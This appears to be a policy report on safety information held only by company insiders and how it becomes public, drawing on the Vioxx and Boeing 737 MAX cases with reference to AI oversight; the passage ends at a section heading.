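# What safety information only company insiders hold: past corporate disclosures and AI oversight

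## What insider-only safety information is and how it becomes public

Companies usually know more about the dangers of their products than anyone outside. They run the tests, choose the designs, receive the complaints and keep the files. Regulators, researchers and customers see only part of this information, often years later, and sometimes only because an employee spoke up or a court forced a company to open its records. The same imbalance exists in artificial intelligence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the most complete information about those models' capabilities and risks.

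Outsiders can find some hazards without the manufacturer's help. For *Protein Powders and Shakes Contain High Levels of Lead*, the American testing organisation Consumer Reports anonymously bought 23 popular products, online and in shops in New York state, and measured the metals in several samples of each. More than two-thirds had more lead in one serving than its experts consider safe in a day. Their limit is a cautious 0.5 micrograms, and the worst product had 7.7. Some manufacturers replied that their products were safe, and one said that the cadmium readings did not match its own tests, but any other laboratory can buy the same products and check.

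Outsiders could not have checked the result of a test that Boeing ran in a flight simulator, as far back as 2012 according to CBS News. The test involved MCAS, software on the new 737 MAX that could push the nose down without a command from the crew. When MCAS switched itself on, a test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The result appeared in six internal reports, but Boeing told neither its customers nor the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had no duty to tell them. Buying the aircraft would not have revealed the pilot's response time, and most pilots did not know that the software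 existed.

### The test

An insider is a person with access to a company's non-public information through work for it, such as an employee, contractor or director. Insider-only information is information that no outsider could have obtained at the time by lawful and ordinary means without relying on the company, an insider or legal compulsion. An outsider could have learned about the lead this way, but not about the 10 seconds. Whether anyone looked makes no difference, so a hazard that any university laboratory could have measured, but none did, is a neglected hazard rather than an insider-only one.

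The test works only on a specific piece of information, because outsiders may be able to discover a danger but not that the company knew about it. Fisher-Price launched the Rock 'n Play, a baby sleeper with a thirty-degree incline, in October 2009. By then American paediatricians had recommended for years that infants sleep on their backs on a firm mattress, and a 2006 study in the *British Medical Journal* had warned of breathing problems in babies who slept in car seats, which are slightly steeper. An outsider could therefore have worked out that the design was risky, but not that the company's own Safety Committee had warned three times, between August 2008 and February 2009, that the product was "unacceptable" without research into how infants would lie in it. Those warnings became public after congressional staff obtained the company's records and the House Committee on Oversight and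 Reform reported them in *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021).

Whether only insiders hold a piece of safety information can depend on the law at the time. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, cite a US law that took effect on 1 October 2007. It requires companies to register most clinical trials of new drugs and to submit the findings to a public database. A result that a drug company could lawfully have kept from the public in 2001 might have been available online a decade later. But a duty to post a trial's findings does not require the company to post every analysis it runs on them.

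A regulator can also hold safety information that the public lacks. Fisher-Price and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency responsible for such goods, both knew of injuries and deaths in the Rock 'n Play as early as 2012. In early 2018 the agency's staff counted 15 dead infants, but parents did not know of that count. The agency explains in the Federal Register that its governing statute requires it to give a manufacturer notice and a chance to comment before it releases information that would identify the company. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and its release fair. These requirements protect safe products from false alarms, but the House Committee on Oversight and Reform found that in this case they left the agency unable to publicise the deaths without long legal proceedings. The public learned of the deaths only because the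 agency sent the data to Consumer Reports by mistake in early 2019. Fisher-Price decided on a recall within days of hearing that Consumer Reports would publish.

It is harder to say whether some medical device reports were insider-only. For about two decades, manufacturers sent many of their injury and malfunction reports to a little-known Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database instead of the public one. KFF Health News found that in 2016 one company, Covidien, put 84 reports in the public database and nearly 10,000 in the hidden one. Anyone could have requested the hidden data under freedom-of-information law, a process that can take up to two years, but few patients, doctors or even FDA officials knew the database existed. A few entries in the public database did mention the programme, so a persistent reader could have found a clue to it. It seems fairest to treat such material as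 open to outsiders once they have a realistic way of knowing what to ask for. This stopped being an issue in 2019, when the FDA put the database online with 5.7 million incidents in it, as KFF Health News reported in *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*.

### Five kinds of safety information

What companies hold about danger falls into five kinds:

- Study results are the findings of trials, surveys and experiments. In April 2001 an internal analysis at the drug company Merck showed a significant increase in deaths among Alzheimer's patients taking rofecoxib, the painkiller sold as Vioxx, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*. Merck disputes the charge that it misreported the risk; its lawyer, quoted in KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*, said that the company had rebutted it in court.
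- Design and test assumptions are the things engineers take for granted when they judge a product safe, such as Boeing's belief that a pilot would react to an MCAS failure in about four seconds.
- Incident records are reports and counts of harm in use, such as the 15 infant deaths.
- Records of knowledge and dissent are the minutes, memos and messages that show who knew of a problem and who objected. The warnings of Fisher-Price's Safety Committee belong here.
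- Insider judgement is an insider's opinion about how dangerous something is, offered without records that others can check. An engineer who resigns and tells a reporter that the product is unsafe, but hands over nothing, is offering insider judgement.

The difference between the last two kinds depends on whether a company document records the opinion. The Boeing pilot's "catastrophic" was an opinion too, but it appears in a company document beside a measured reaction time, so it carries different weight as evidence than the same word spoken in an interview years later.

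### Seven routes out of the company

Disclosure occurs when non-public safety information reaches a regulator, a court or the public, no matter who causes it. The simplest route is voluntary publication, in which the company decides what to release and when. AI developers do this in system cards, their reports on a model's tests, abilities and risks. Bommasani and colleagues quote an April 2025 system card in which OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

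Mandatory filing takes away part of that choice by requiring the company to send certain facts to an agency or a public register. Device makers' injury reports reached the FDA this way. But the public may never see what the agency receives, and the rules may not cover the fact that matters. For example, no rule required Fisher-Price to give the safety agency any evidence that babies could sleep safely at an angle.

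In an inspection, officials collect the information themselves. A regulator may visit a plant or examine files, and a legislature may demand records and question staff. After the second 737 MAX crash, the House transportation committee sent 12 letters requesting records, received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the aviation regulator, airlines and others, and held two dozen official interviews.

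Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a party can be compelled to hand over internal documents. *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals* reports that by April 2023 one public archive held more than 3 million documents from lawsuits against opioid makers, distributors and pharmacies. But discovery can't begin until someone sues, which is usually after someone has been hurt, and the documents go to the opposing lawyers, not automatically to the public. When more than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims against the drug company Wyeth over breast cancer and hormone therapy, about 1,500 documents on its use of ghostwriters became public only after a medical journal and *The New York Times* intervened and persuaded the court to unseal them. The expert witness who describes this in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* had been able to read them during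 the case.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. A leak is the unauthorised release of non-public material by anyone, for any reason or by accident. In the last route, outside detection, someone measures the product or its effects without relying on the company, as Consumer Reports did with protein powder. *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, an opinion article in Scientific American, reports that in the 1950s Arie Jan Haagen-Smit, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, proved that car exhaust was causing California's smog, which the car industry's own engineers had not done.

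Whistleblowing, leaking and discovery are distinct, although all three can end with a confidential memo in a newspaper. A whistleblower may report a problem without leaking anything. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers and found that half had first reported the problem inside their own organisation. A leak can also happen without a whistleblower, as when the safety agency released the Rock 'n Play data by mistake, with no insider involved. In discovery, the company itself must hand over the papers, so no employee has to take a risk. In everyday usage, "whistleblower" has a broader meaning than it does here. The 30 cases include Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who took on the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Neither was an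 insider, so both count as outside detection by the definition used here.

### The main cases, and who gets the credit

The main corporate cases cover most of these kinds of information and routes to disclosure. Each date range is approximate and runs from early internal knowledge to public disclosure.

| Company | Product | Years | Kind of information | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies | Cigarettes | 1950s–1990s | Study results; records of knowledge | Discovery |
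| Merck | Vioxx | 2001–2008 | Study results | Discovery |
| General Motors | Ignition switch | Early 2000s–2014 | Records of knowledge; incident records | Discovery, then official investigation |
| Volkswagen | Diesel cars | 2006–2015 | Design | Outside detection |
| Boeing | 737 MAX | 2012–2020 | Design and test assumptions | Congressional investigation, with help from whistleblowers |
| Fisher-Price | Rock 'n Play | 2012–2019 | Incident records | Regulator's mistaken release |
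| Facebook | Instagram | 2019–2021 | Study results | Whistleblower |

Of the seven cases, only the Facebook disclosure rests mainly on a whistleblower. Seven well-known cases are weak evidence by themselves, but a much larger review found a similar pattern. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* (Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues, 2014) searched the medical literature up to April 2011 and found 361 studies based on internal company documents. The documents came from litigation in 350 of those studies and from a whistleblower in one.

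Tobacco accounts for 325 of the studies in that sample, and the tobacco lawsuits left unusually large public archives. The pattern is weaker but still present in the other 36 studies, of which 26 used documents from litigation and none used a whistleblower's. The sources look more mixed in research on the chemical industry. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets* (Dong and Gagnon, 2025) reviewed 18 papers and found that 15 used documents from litigation and seven used leaked memos, with many papers drawing on more than one source. Both reviews probably understate what whistleblowers contribute, because they count only research based on documents and so miss, for example, a person who warns a regulator by telephone.

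The Boeing case shows how whistleblowers can get credit for information that came out another way. According to the Scientific American article, the media routinely referred to disclosures by "Boeing whistle-blowers", and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that numerous whistleblowers brought it records and information. But for the simulator result, the committee cites a Boeing engineering document from March 2016 with a Bates number, the serial number lawyers stamp on papers produced in a legal proceeding or investigation. Whistleblowers may still have told the committee's staff what to ask for, which would leave little trace in the footnotes. They can also make information public sooner. One tobacco study relied on a whistleblower's documents, and the same papers later came out through litigation.

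## Trial results a company had a duty to report: Vioxx

In February 2001, more than three years before Merck stopped selling Vioxx, the FDA posted evidence that the drug might cause heart attacks. The internal Merck documents that lawsuits made public added only an analysis of deaths in two other trials and a record of what people at Merck knew when the company described its results to a medical journal and to the FDA.

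### The drug and its largest trial

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller of a type that people with arthritis may take for years. Older drugs of this type, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block both COX-2, an enzyme that promotes pain and swelling, and COX-1, an enzyme that helps maintain the stomach lining. They therefore relieve pain but can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001) lists the approved doses as 12.5 to 25 milligrams a day for osteoarthritis and 50 milligrams a day for acute pain, the higher dose being supported by studies of up to five days.

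The way Vioxx worked gave reason to worry about the heart from the start. COX-2 also helps make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clots, while COX-1 helps make thromboxane, which encourages them. A drug that reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane could make clots more likely. The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports that the FDA's medical reviewers saw a need for more studies of this risk. The first trials had produced too few heart problems to judge it.

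Merck's largest early trial had a different purpose. VIGOR, the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research study, tested whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen. Investigators at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. They randomly assigned 4,047 to take 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and 4,029 to take a standard dose of naproxen. Half the patients were in the study for nine months or more. Writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, reported 2.1 serious stomach events per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 4.5 with naproxen. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.)

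Heart attacks, however, were more common with rofecoxib. Bombardier and colleagues gave only percentages, not counts, reporting heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen. They presented this as a lower rate with naproxen, a relative risk of 0.2, so readers had to invert the ratio to see that heart attacks were four or five times as common with rofecoxib. They added that 4% of the patients had a medical history that called for protective aspirin, and that among the rest the difference was not statistically significant.

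### The three missing heart attacks

Those percentages represented 17 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen. By the end of the trial, there had been 20 with rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a warning notice from the journal's editors, reported that including the three missing heart attacks raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00. Among patients with no reason to take aspirin, it rose from 2.25 to 3.00. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.00 figure, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.91 to 12.78, which just includes 1, the value for no difference.

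The editors were more troubled that some authors had known of the extra heart attacks. A Merck memo dated 5 July 2000 showed that at least two of them knew at least two weeks before submitting their first revision, and four and a half months before publication. Curfman and colleagues also found, from a computer diskette, that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000.

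According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Thomas Schnitzer and his co-authors on the paper made the same argument in a letter to the *New England Journal*, and Schnitzer defended it in an interview with the trade magazine Pharm Exec. An advance cut-off is normally a safeguard, because it stops a company from choosing the date after seeing the results. But the paper did not apply this cut-off to the stomach results. The editors' figures for the 17 heart attacks cover 2,315 patient-years on rofecoxib, up to 10 February 2000. The paper's 56 stomach events, at the FDA's more exact rate of 2.08 per 100 patient-years, imply about 2,690 patient-years, nearly the whole trial. The paper therefore counted the drug's benefit for about a month longer than its most serious harm. It also stated that the study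 design did not specify a separate analysis of cardiovascular events, so the cut-off presumably came from a later plan.

A timeline in CMAJ shows that Merck reported the three heart attacks to the FDA in August 2000, and that the FDA posted a review with all 20 on 8 February 2001. The editors who had published the trial saw the new figure that year but assumed that the authors had received it too late to use. They learned otherwise in November 2005, when the memo came to light during Curfman's deposition for a Vioxx trial, according to HealthDay's *Vioxx Drama Echoes Earlier Concerns About Missing Data*. For nearly five years, anyone could look up the number of heart attacks but could not find out that two authors had known it before publishing a lower one.

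### What anyone could read in 2001

The review appeared on the day that a committee of outside arthritis specialists met to advise the FDA on VIGOR. In *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, Li, an FDA statistician, gave them the wider cardiovascular results. Independent reviewers had confirmed serious clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen. A broader count included every cardiovascular problem that the trial's doctors considered serious, and it found 111 patients on rofecoxib and 50 on naproxen. Li called this "clear evidence" of a higher risk than with naproxen. Serious adverse events of all kinds were also more common with rofecoxib (378 against 315), even though it was safer for the stomach. But Li doubted how far the trial's results applied elsewhere, because the dose was high and the patients had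 a disease for which the FDA had not yet approved the drug.

In August 2001, three cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic used these documents in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001). They reviewed the published trials of rofecoxib and a rival drug, celecoxib, and added the cardiovascular data that the manufacturers had sent to the FDA. They put the relative risk of a serious clotting event in VIGOR at 2.38. They also compared yearly heart attack rates, which were 0.74% among people who took rofecoxib in VIGOR and 0.52% among people who took a placebo in four older aspirin trials.

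Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison with the aspirin trials was weak, because rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of a heart attack. Their paper also wrongly states that no patient who qualified for aspirin had a heart attack, whereas Bombardier and colleagues had reported that 38% of VIGOR's heart attacks occurred in such patients. Mukherjee and colleagues asked for a trial designed to measure the drug's effect on the heart, and for caution in the meantime with patients already at risk. They did not claim to have proved that the drug was dangerous.

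Berman (2021) goes further and argues that a careful editor should have seen the defects in the VIGOR paper and that the FDA's committee avoided its duty to acknowledge the risk. If Berman is right, the journal and the regulator both failed to act on information they already had.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

Merck explained the VIGOR result by saying that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, so rofecoxib only looked harmful by comparison. The idea had some support. Aspirin protects the heart by stopping blood platelets from clumping, and in laboratory tests naproxen reduced clumping by 93%, about as much as low-dose aspirin. Mukherjee and colleagues also cited a study in which a related painkiller, flurbiprofen, cut heart attacks by 70%. Merck noted in its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) that its other studies had found no discernible difference in cardiovascular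 safety between rofecoxib and either placebo or painkillers other than naproxen.

But if rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four out of every five heart attacks. The two groups in VIGOR were almost equal in size, and there were 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the naproxen group. An interviewer later asked Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, whether there had been any evidence for the theory. "There was very little evidence," she replied in PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock*. She said that the advisory committee could not tell what had caused the difference and that the decision was to put the results on the label.

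According to a Senate Finance Committee document, 22 months passed between June 2000, when Merck gave the FDA the findings, and April 2002, when the Vioxx label changed. Merck promoted the drug throughout.

VIGOR could not settle the matter because it had no placebo group. But Merck was also running placebo-controlled trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

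Merck tested rofecoxib in the hope that it would prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Protocol 091 followed 692 patients for a year, and protocol 078 enrolled 1,457 and ran for up to four years. Both trials used 25 milligrams a day, an approved long-term dose and half the dose used in VIGOR. Merck cited early data on clotting events from these trials as evidence that the drug did not harm the heart, but the deaths in the trials were evidence against that conclusion.

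Trials usually count deaths in one of two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every death in the patient's randomly assigned group, even if the patient had stopped taking the pills. An on-treatment analysis counts only deaths that occur while patients are taking the drug or shortly afterwards, here within 14 days. On-treatment analysis can be more sensitive if a drug does harm only while people take it. But it misses deaths the drug caused if the harm lasts, or if the drug makes people ill and they stop taking it before they die. Merck's own plan for the safety data in these trials called for an intention-to-treat analysis.

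On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician did that analysis in an internal memo. In July the company sent the FDA different counts. Psaty and Kronmal set the two side by side:

| Trial | Count | Deaths, rofecoxib | Deaths, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 091 | Internal, April 2001 | 13 of 346 | 3 of 346 |
| 091 | Sent to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 of 346 | 8 of 346 |
| 078 | Internal, April 2001 | 21 of 723 | 9 of 732 |
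| 078 | Sent to the FDA, July 2001 | 15 of 721 | 9 of 729 |

For protocol 078, counting only on-treatment deaths removed six from the rofecoxib group and none from the placebo group. For protocol 091, the company extended the count to three months after the trial, which added one death with rofecoxib and five with placebo. Both changes narrowed the gap, and the totals went from 34 deaths with rofecoxib and 12 with placebo to 29 and 17. In the memo, patients on rofecoxib died at about three times the rate of those on placebo. Merck told the FDA that its review of the deaths did not identify a specific increased risk.

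Even so, the FDA noticed the excess deaths in protocol 091. On 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the bodies that protect patients in trials knew of them, and whether those bodies had commented on the ethics of continuing protocol 078. Merck answered that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It added that protocol 078 had no safety monitoring board, and that it had not given the data to the ethics committees at the trial's sites because it saw no safety issue. Yet slides that Merck had circulated for an internal meeting on 6 November put the risk of death at about two and a half times that with placebo. By then the two methods of counting deaths gave similar results, a relative risk of 2.56 by intention-to-treat and 2.43 on treatment, and chance was an unlikely explanation for either.

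Protocol 078 continued for about two more years. During that time 20 more patients died in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

The journal articles on the two trials, from 2004 and 2005, did include deaths, and the figures scattered through their text add up to 50 with rofecoxib and 22 with placebo. Neither article included a test of whether chance could explain the difference, and both concluded that patients tolerated the drug well. The article on protocol 091 described that trial's deaths as "non-drug related". The internal memo became public as an exhibit in a New Jersey lawsuit that went to trial in 2005, and Psaty and Kronmal published their study of it in 2008.

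Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck, which is a reason to check the work. Others could check it because he and Psaty relied on public exhibits and put the documents online. His reanalysis of the complete data found a death rate about twice that with placebo, compared with three times in the memo. But it included more deaths, 57 with Vioxx and 29 with placebo. Heart disease accounted for much of the excess, with 21 deaths against 6. Merck told American Medical News (2008) that the charges were "false, misleading or lack context" and that it had provided complete mortality data. It had done so in 2003, but that does not explain why the FDA had to wait two years for an analysis Merck had already done.

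### Who wrote the articles

In a companion study in the same issue, Joseph Ross and colleagues used the litigation documents to trace who had drafted the medical literature on Vioxx. According to American Medical News, they accused Merck of hiring outside writers to produce articles and of naming prestigious academics as lead authors of trials they had done little work on. Merck rejected these accusations too.

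The evidence of ghostwriting is good for some articles and poor for others. A writer for The Rheumatologist, a magazine for arthritis specialists, searched the same public database and confirmed several examples. But for one implicated review article, the only document naming its author was an unrelated grant application that cited the author's work and had been sent to another company a decade earlier. Public access to the documents allowed Ross and colleagues to make their case and a sceptical reader to find this error.

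Readers could sometimes see Merck's influence without a leaked draft. The article on protocol 078 disclosed that eight of its 11 authors were Merck employees.

### When the risk became visible, and to whom

Two groups of researchers later asked how early someone could have detected the danger by pooling the trials. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, used published studies and FDA files and concluded that the extra risk of heart attack was evident by the end of 2000. Their overall relative risk was 2.24 (confidence interval 1.24 to 4.02). Most of the signal, however, came from comparisons with naproxen. American Family Physician's *Tips from Other Journals* reproduces the separate relative risks, which were 2.93 against naproxen and 1.04 against placebo. The placebo estimate was imprecise, and its interval of 0.34 to 3.12 is compatible with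 a drug that triples the risk. The public data in 2000 therefore justified alarm but could not rule out Merck's explanation.

Ross and colleagues returned to the question in 2009 with data on individual patients from 30 placebo-controlled trials, some of them unpublished. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports their finding that, by December 2000, the rate of death or a clotting event was 118% higher with rofecoxib than with placebo. With data up to June 2001 it was 35% higher, and by September 2004 it was 43% higher. Only Merck had these data at the time. The sharp drop within six months suggests that the first estimate was unstable, but every later estimate also showed a higher rate with rofecoxib. Merck called the methods flawed, and MDedge notes that all the authors had consulted for plaintiffs against the company.

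The argument ended with APPROVe, a trial that randomly assigned 2,587 people with a history of bowel polyps to 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day or a placebo for three years, according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008). In September 2004 Merck learned that the rofecoxib group had had more cardiovascular events, a difference it said began after 18 months of treatment. It withdrew the drug on 30 September. In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol put the excess at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. The comparison group took a placebo rather than naproxen, so naproxen could not explain the result. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, took the view that large enough randomised trials had provided no conclusive evidence before then. That view is compatible with the pooled analyses if one accepts that a regulator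 should act before the evidence is conclusive.

David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist who had studied the medical records of patients who took Vioxx, testified to the Senate Finance Committee that November. He said the FDA had resisted his findings and failed to protect the public. The press often calls him the Vioxx whistleblower, but he was an insider at the regulator, not at Merck. Only he and his colleagues could reveal how the FDA had treated its own scientists. The heart risk was already public, and his study did not rely on Merck's files.

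### What passed the insider-only test

The case divides as follows:

| Information | Inside Merck | Public | Insider-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More heart attacks in VIGOR with rofecoxib than with naproxen | 2000 | November 2000 at the latest | Not after publication |
| The three missing heart attacks | July 2000 | February 2001 | Yes, for about seven months |
| Two authors' knowledge of them | July 2000 | November 2005 | Yes |
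| Higher risk in the pooled public trials | – | Available from the end of 2000 | No |
| Excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials | April 2001 | 2004 and 2005, without analysis | Yes, until then |
| Merck's internal analysis of those deaths | April 2001 | 2005, as a court exhibit | Yes |
| Who drafted certain articles | At the time of writing | 2008 | Yes, where the documents bear it out |

The pooled risk was a neglected hazard, because outsiders could have calculated it but nobody published the calculation for several years. The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials are the clearest case of safety information that only insiders held, because no outsider could have counted them and the trials compared Vioxx with a placebo, whereas VIGOR had no placebo group.

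The 2007 duty to post trial findings would have made the results of protocol 091 public once that trial ended. But protocol 078 was still running when Merck's statistician wrote the memo, so the duty would have done little to protect its patients. Their main protection would have been an independent monitoring board with access to the death counts. Psaty and Kronmal believe such a board would have stopped the trial early.

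A duty to post results also depends on enforcement. A September 2007 government inspection report, cited by Psaty and Kronmal, found that the FDA could not identify all the clinical trials under way and relied on voluntary compliance to correct significant violations. Registration helps the agency identify trials. The agency carried out few inspections, and these mostly checked data after the fact instead of protecting the people in the trials.

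## Design changes and assumptions the regulator did not know: the Boeing 737 MAX

The FDA depended on Merck's death counts in the Vioxx case, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was much more directly involved in reviewing the 737 MAX. Its engineers reviewed parts of the design, its staff watched test flights, and Boeing told it about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. Yet the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn about the software did not know how powerful it had become. Boeing never gave the FAA some of the most important facts. Other facts reached the agency in pieces, and nobody there put them together.

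### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits so low that Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one manoeuvre that the FAA requires for certification, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken when it should have stayed smooth.

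Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to correct this. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the MAX's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

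The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. An earlier MCAS that Boeing built for an Air Force refuelling tanker had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

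Boeing also made the MAX version of MCAS more powerful during development. At first it worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day the same aircraft took off as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another bad sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines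 flight 302, which crashed with 157 people on board. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees, called authorised representatives, judge on its behalf whether parts of a new aircraft's design meet the rules. This gives the agency access to expertise it lacks, but it also means that people must scrutinise their own employer. The same difficulty arises when AI developers assess their own models. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

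The FAA initially retained approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later. The FAA therefore gave up its last formal review of MCAS after the software had become more powerful.

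The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which authorised representatives on the MAX failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it acknowledged that not all of them broke FAA rules. A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey is stronger evidence than one employee's complaint because it is a company record of many people's answers, but it does not show that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS.

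### The slow pilot and the four-second rule

Two pilots took part in the simulator test in which one took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. The other, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. An engineer described these results to both pilots in an email on 1 November 2012. The engineer asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would react fast enough for Boeing to rate the failure "hazardous", or whether Boeing should rate it "catastrophic" because some would not.

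A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out dependence on one sensor, because FAA guidance holds that the failure of a single part should not be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing chose "hazardous" because it assumed that pilots would have the training to recognise the problem and would work as a team. With that rating, its assessment did not call for a second sensor. Boeing later removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, so most crews never got the knowledge that the engineer had asked about.

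The slow response was a warning that the safety rating depended on crews reacting faster than a professional test pilot had, although one response from two pilots cannot show how often crews would fail. At least four authorised representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received the internal documents that recorded the result, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, the two most senior managers of the MAX programme, said they had not known about it.

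The committee made it public at a hearing on 30 October 2019, a year after the Lion Air crash. Five weeks later Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was unaware of it.

Boeing and the FAA both relied on the four-second assumption, which came from the FAA's own guidance, but only Boeing had a test result that contradicted it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the guidance in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House committee quotes its finding that no studies supported the guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to a failure. In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included all the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off, so Boeing's pilots had faced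 an easier problem than the crews of the two flights did.

### "An addition to Speed Trim"

In May 2013, Boeing employees met to decide how to describe MCAS. An email in June summarised their concern: "If we emphasize MCAS is a new function there may be" more certification work and training. They planned to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. An entry in Boeing's tracking database gave cost as a reason, because every new term meant changes to manuals and training.

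Boeing had a large financial interest in avoiding extra pilot training. Under a 2011 contract, it owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so the discounts could have totaled nearly $400 million.

Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the software's existence from regulators and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. Boeing showed Southwest two slides about MCAS in 2014, but that was before the redesign, and the airline's pilots say they never heard of the software. By the test used here, the plan to play down MCAS was insider-only information,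 but the software's existence was not. The committee found no evidence that the representative who approved the plan told the FAA about it, and the email became public only in 2020.

The plan probably had some effect. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only under limited conditions, and that the FAA therefore did not review it in more detail. The certification process produced 88 issue papers on the MAX's features, none of which dealt specifically with MCAS.

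### What the chief technical pilot told the FAA

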